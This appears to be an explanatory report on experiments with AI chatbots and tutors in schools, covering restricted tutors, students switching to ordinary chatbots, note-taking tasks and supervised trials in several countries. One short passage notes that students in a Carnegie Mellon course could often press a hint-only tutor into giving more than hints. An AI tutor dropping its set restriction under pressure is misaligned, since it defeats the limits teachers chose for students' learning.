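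The wrong restriction can also do harm. In Berlin, students who had to read for ten minutes before using a tutor gained less from it than students who could ask questions from the start, though the difference could be due to chance. Unlike withholding answers, a delay doesn't make students do more of the work themselves once they have the tutor.

### The other chatbot

Lehmann and colleagues think customized chatbots suit supervised settings, but students do most of their studying unsupervised, where little stops those who dislike a restricted chatbot from opening an ordinary one. A course's own tool may matter little. Among the Chilean students who didn't get the guidance emails, only 49 percent used the course assistant before the final exam, although it was free and had the old exams in it.

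Students may use a restricted chatbot less even if it teaches them more. According to *The Answer Machine*, students in Li, Liu and Ye's experiment rated the restricted chatbot as more useful and said they preferred it, but they used the standard one 12.9 percent more.

The two chatbots' effects in that experiment allow a rough estimate of how much switching a course could tolerate. Suppose that a course provides the restricted chatbot, but that a share *s* of students practice with standard ChatGPT instead. Compared with a class that has only a search engine, the average exam score changes by:

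9.2 × (1 − s) − 4.2 × s

If half the students switch to standard ChatGPT, the class still gains 2.5 points. The gain falls to zero when 69 percent switch. That threshold could be lower if the students who switch are also the ones who lose most from having answers on demand. But if everyone would otherwise have used standard ChatGPT, the restricted version is an improvement even if only a few students keep using it.

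Students can also get around the restrictions on some tutors. In the proof course at Carnegie Mellon, students could often get more than hints from the tutor if they pressed it, so a school should try to get answers out of a tutor before relying on it.

### Adding a task instead of restricting the chatbot

A teacher who can't control the chatbot can still ask students to do something with its answers. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, completed by early 2025, that tried this with 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England. The students studied two passages, and for each one they used a chatbot, took notes or did both. They took tests on the passages three days later.

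Kreijkes and colleagues found that students understood and remembered passages better when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they only used the chatbot. Most students still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. The study had no group that only read the passages, so its results don't show whether using the chatbot alone was better or worse than just reading.

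In Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*, the researchers suggest that students first explore a text with the chatbot and then write their own notes, without being able to paste. This lets them ask about whatever confuses them, but they still have to put the material into their own words. It works best in a classroom, because a student at home can have a chatbot write the notes too.

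### Supervised lessons and purpose-built tools

Supporters of AI in schools often cite larger or more favorable trials in which teachers or designers decided most of what students did with the tool. Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), compared a tutor designed for a college physics course with active learning classes, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), students with the tutor learned more and reported higher engagement. Active learning is harder to beat than a textbook, so this is a good result for the tutor, but it doesn't show what students would have done with ChatGPT.

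Students in the Nigerian trial used an ordinary product, Microsoft Copilot, but in after-school English sessions guided by teachers. *From chalkboards to chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), a World Bank paper, reports on 759 secondary school students. Those in the sessions scored 0.24 SD higher in English and 0.21 SD higher on their regular school exam. Demombynes quotes a gain of 0.31 SD for Nigeria, which is probably the paper's total and so also counts the AI and computer skills that the sessions taught directly.

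In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classrooms either continued as usual or used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of each week's lessons. After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 SD higher on a test taken without AI. *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (The Context, 2026) cautions that students there start from a low level in mathematics, so any good program has more room to produce a large gain.

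The largest trial, *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), studied exercise software that used AI to choose problems for each student. It didn't test a chatbot, so its results aren't evidence for or against ChatGPT. The trial assigned 8,647 primary school students in rural China to this software, to similar software without the AI feature, or to other activities. The AI version didn't raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a trivial gain.

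None of these trials shows the effects of open access. In the classroom trials, students used a chatbot at set times on work chosen by a teacher, who could see if they were just collecting answers. With open access, students decide whether to start, what to ask for and when to stop. The same student could gain from using a chatbot in supervised lessons and lose from using it for unsupervised homework.

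A trial registered in July 2026 could provide half of that comparison. In *Learning with Machines*, Chen (2026) plans daily two-hour sessions with Doubao for ninth graders in eight rural Chinese middle schools. Each session has six fixed steps, beginning with a short test and feedback. Students in the county studied by Strömberg and colleagues also used Doubao, among other chatbots, for homework, but without set steps.
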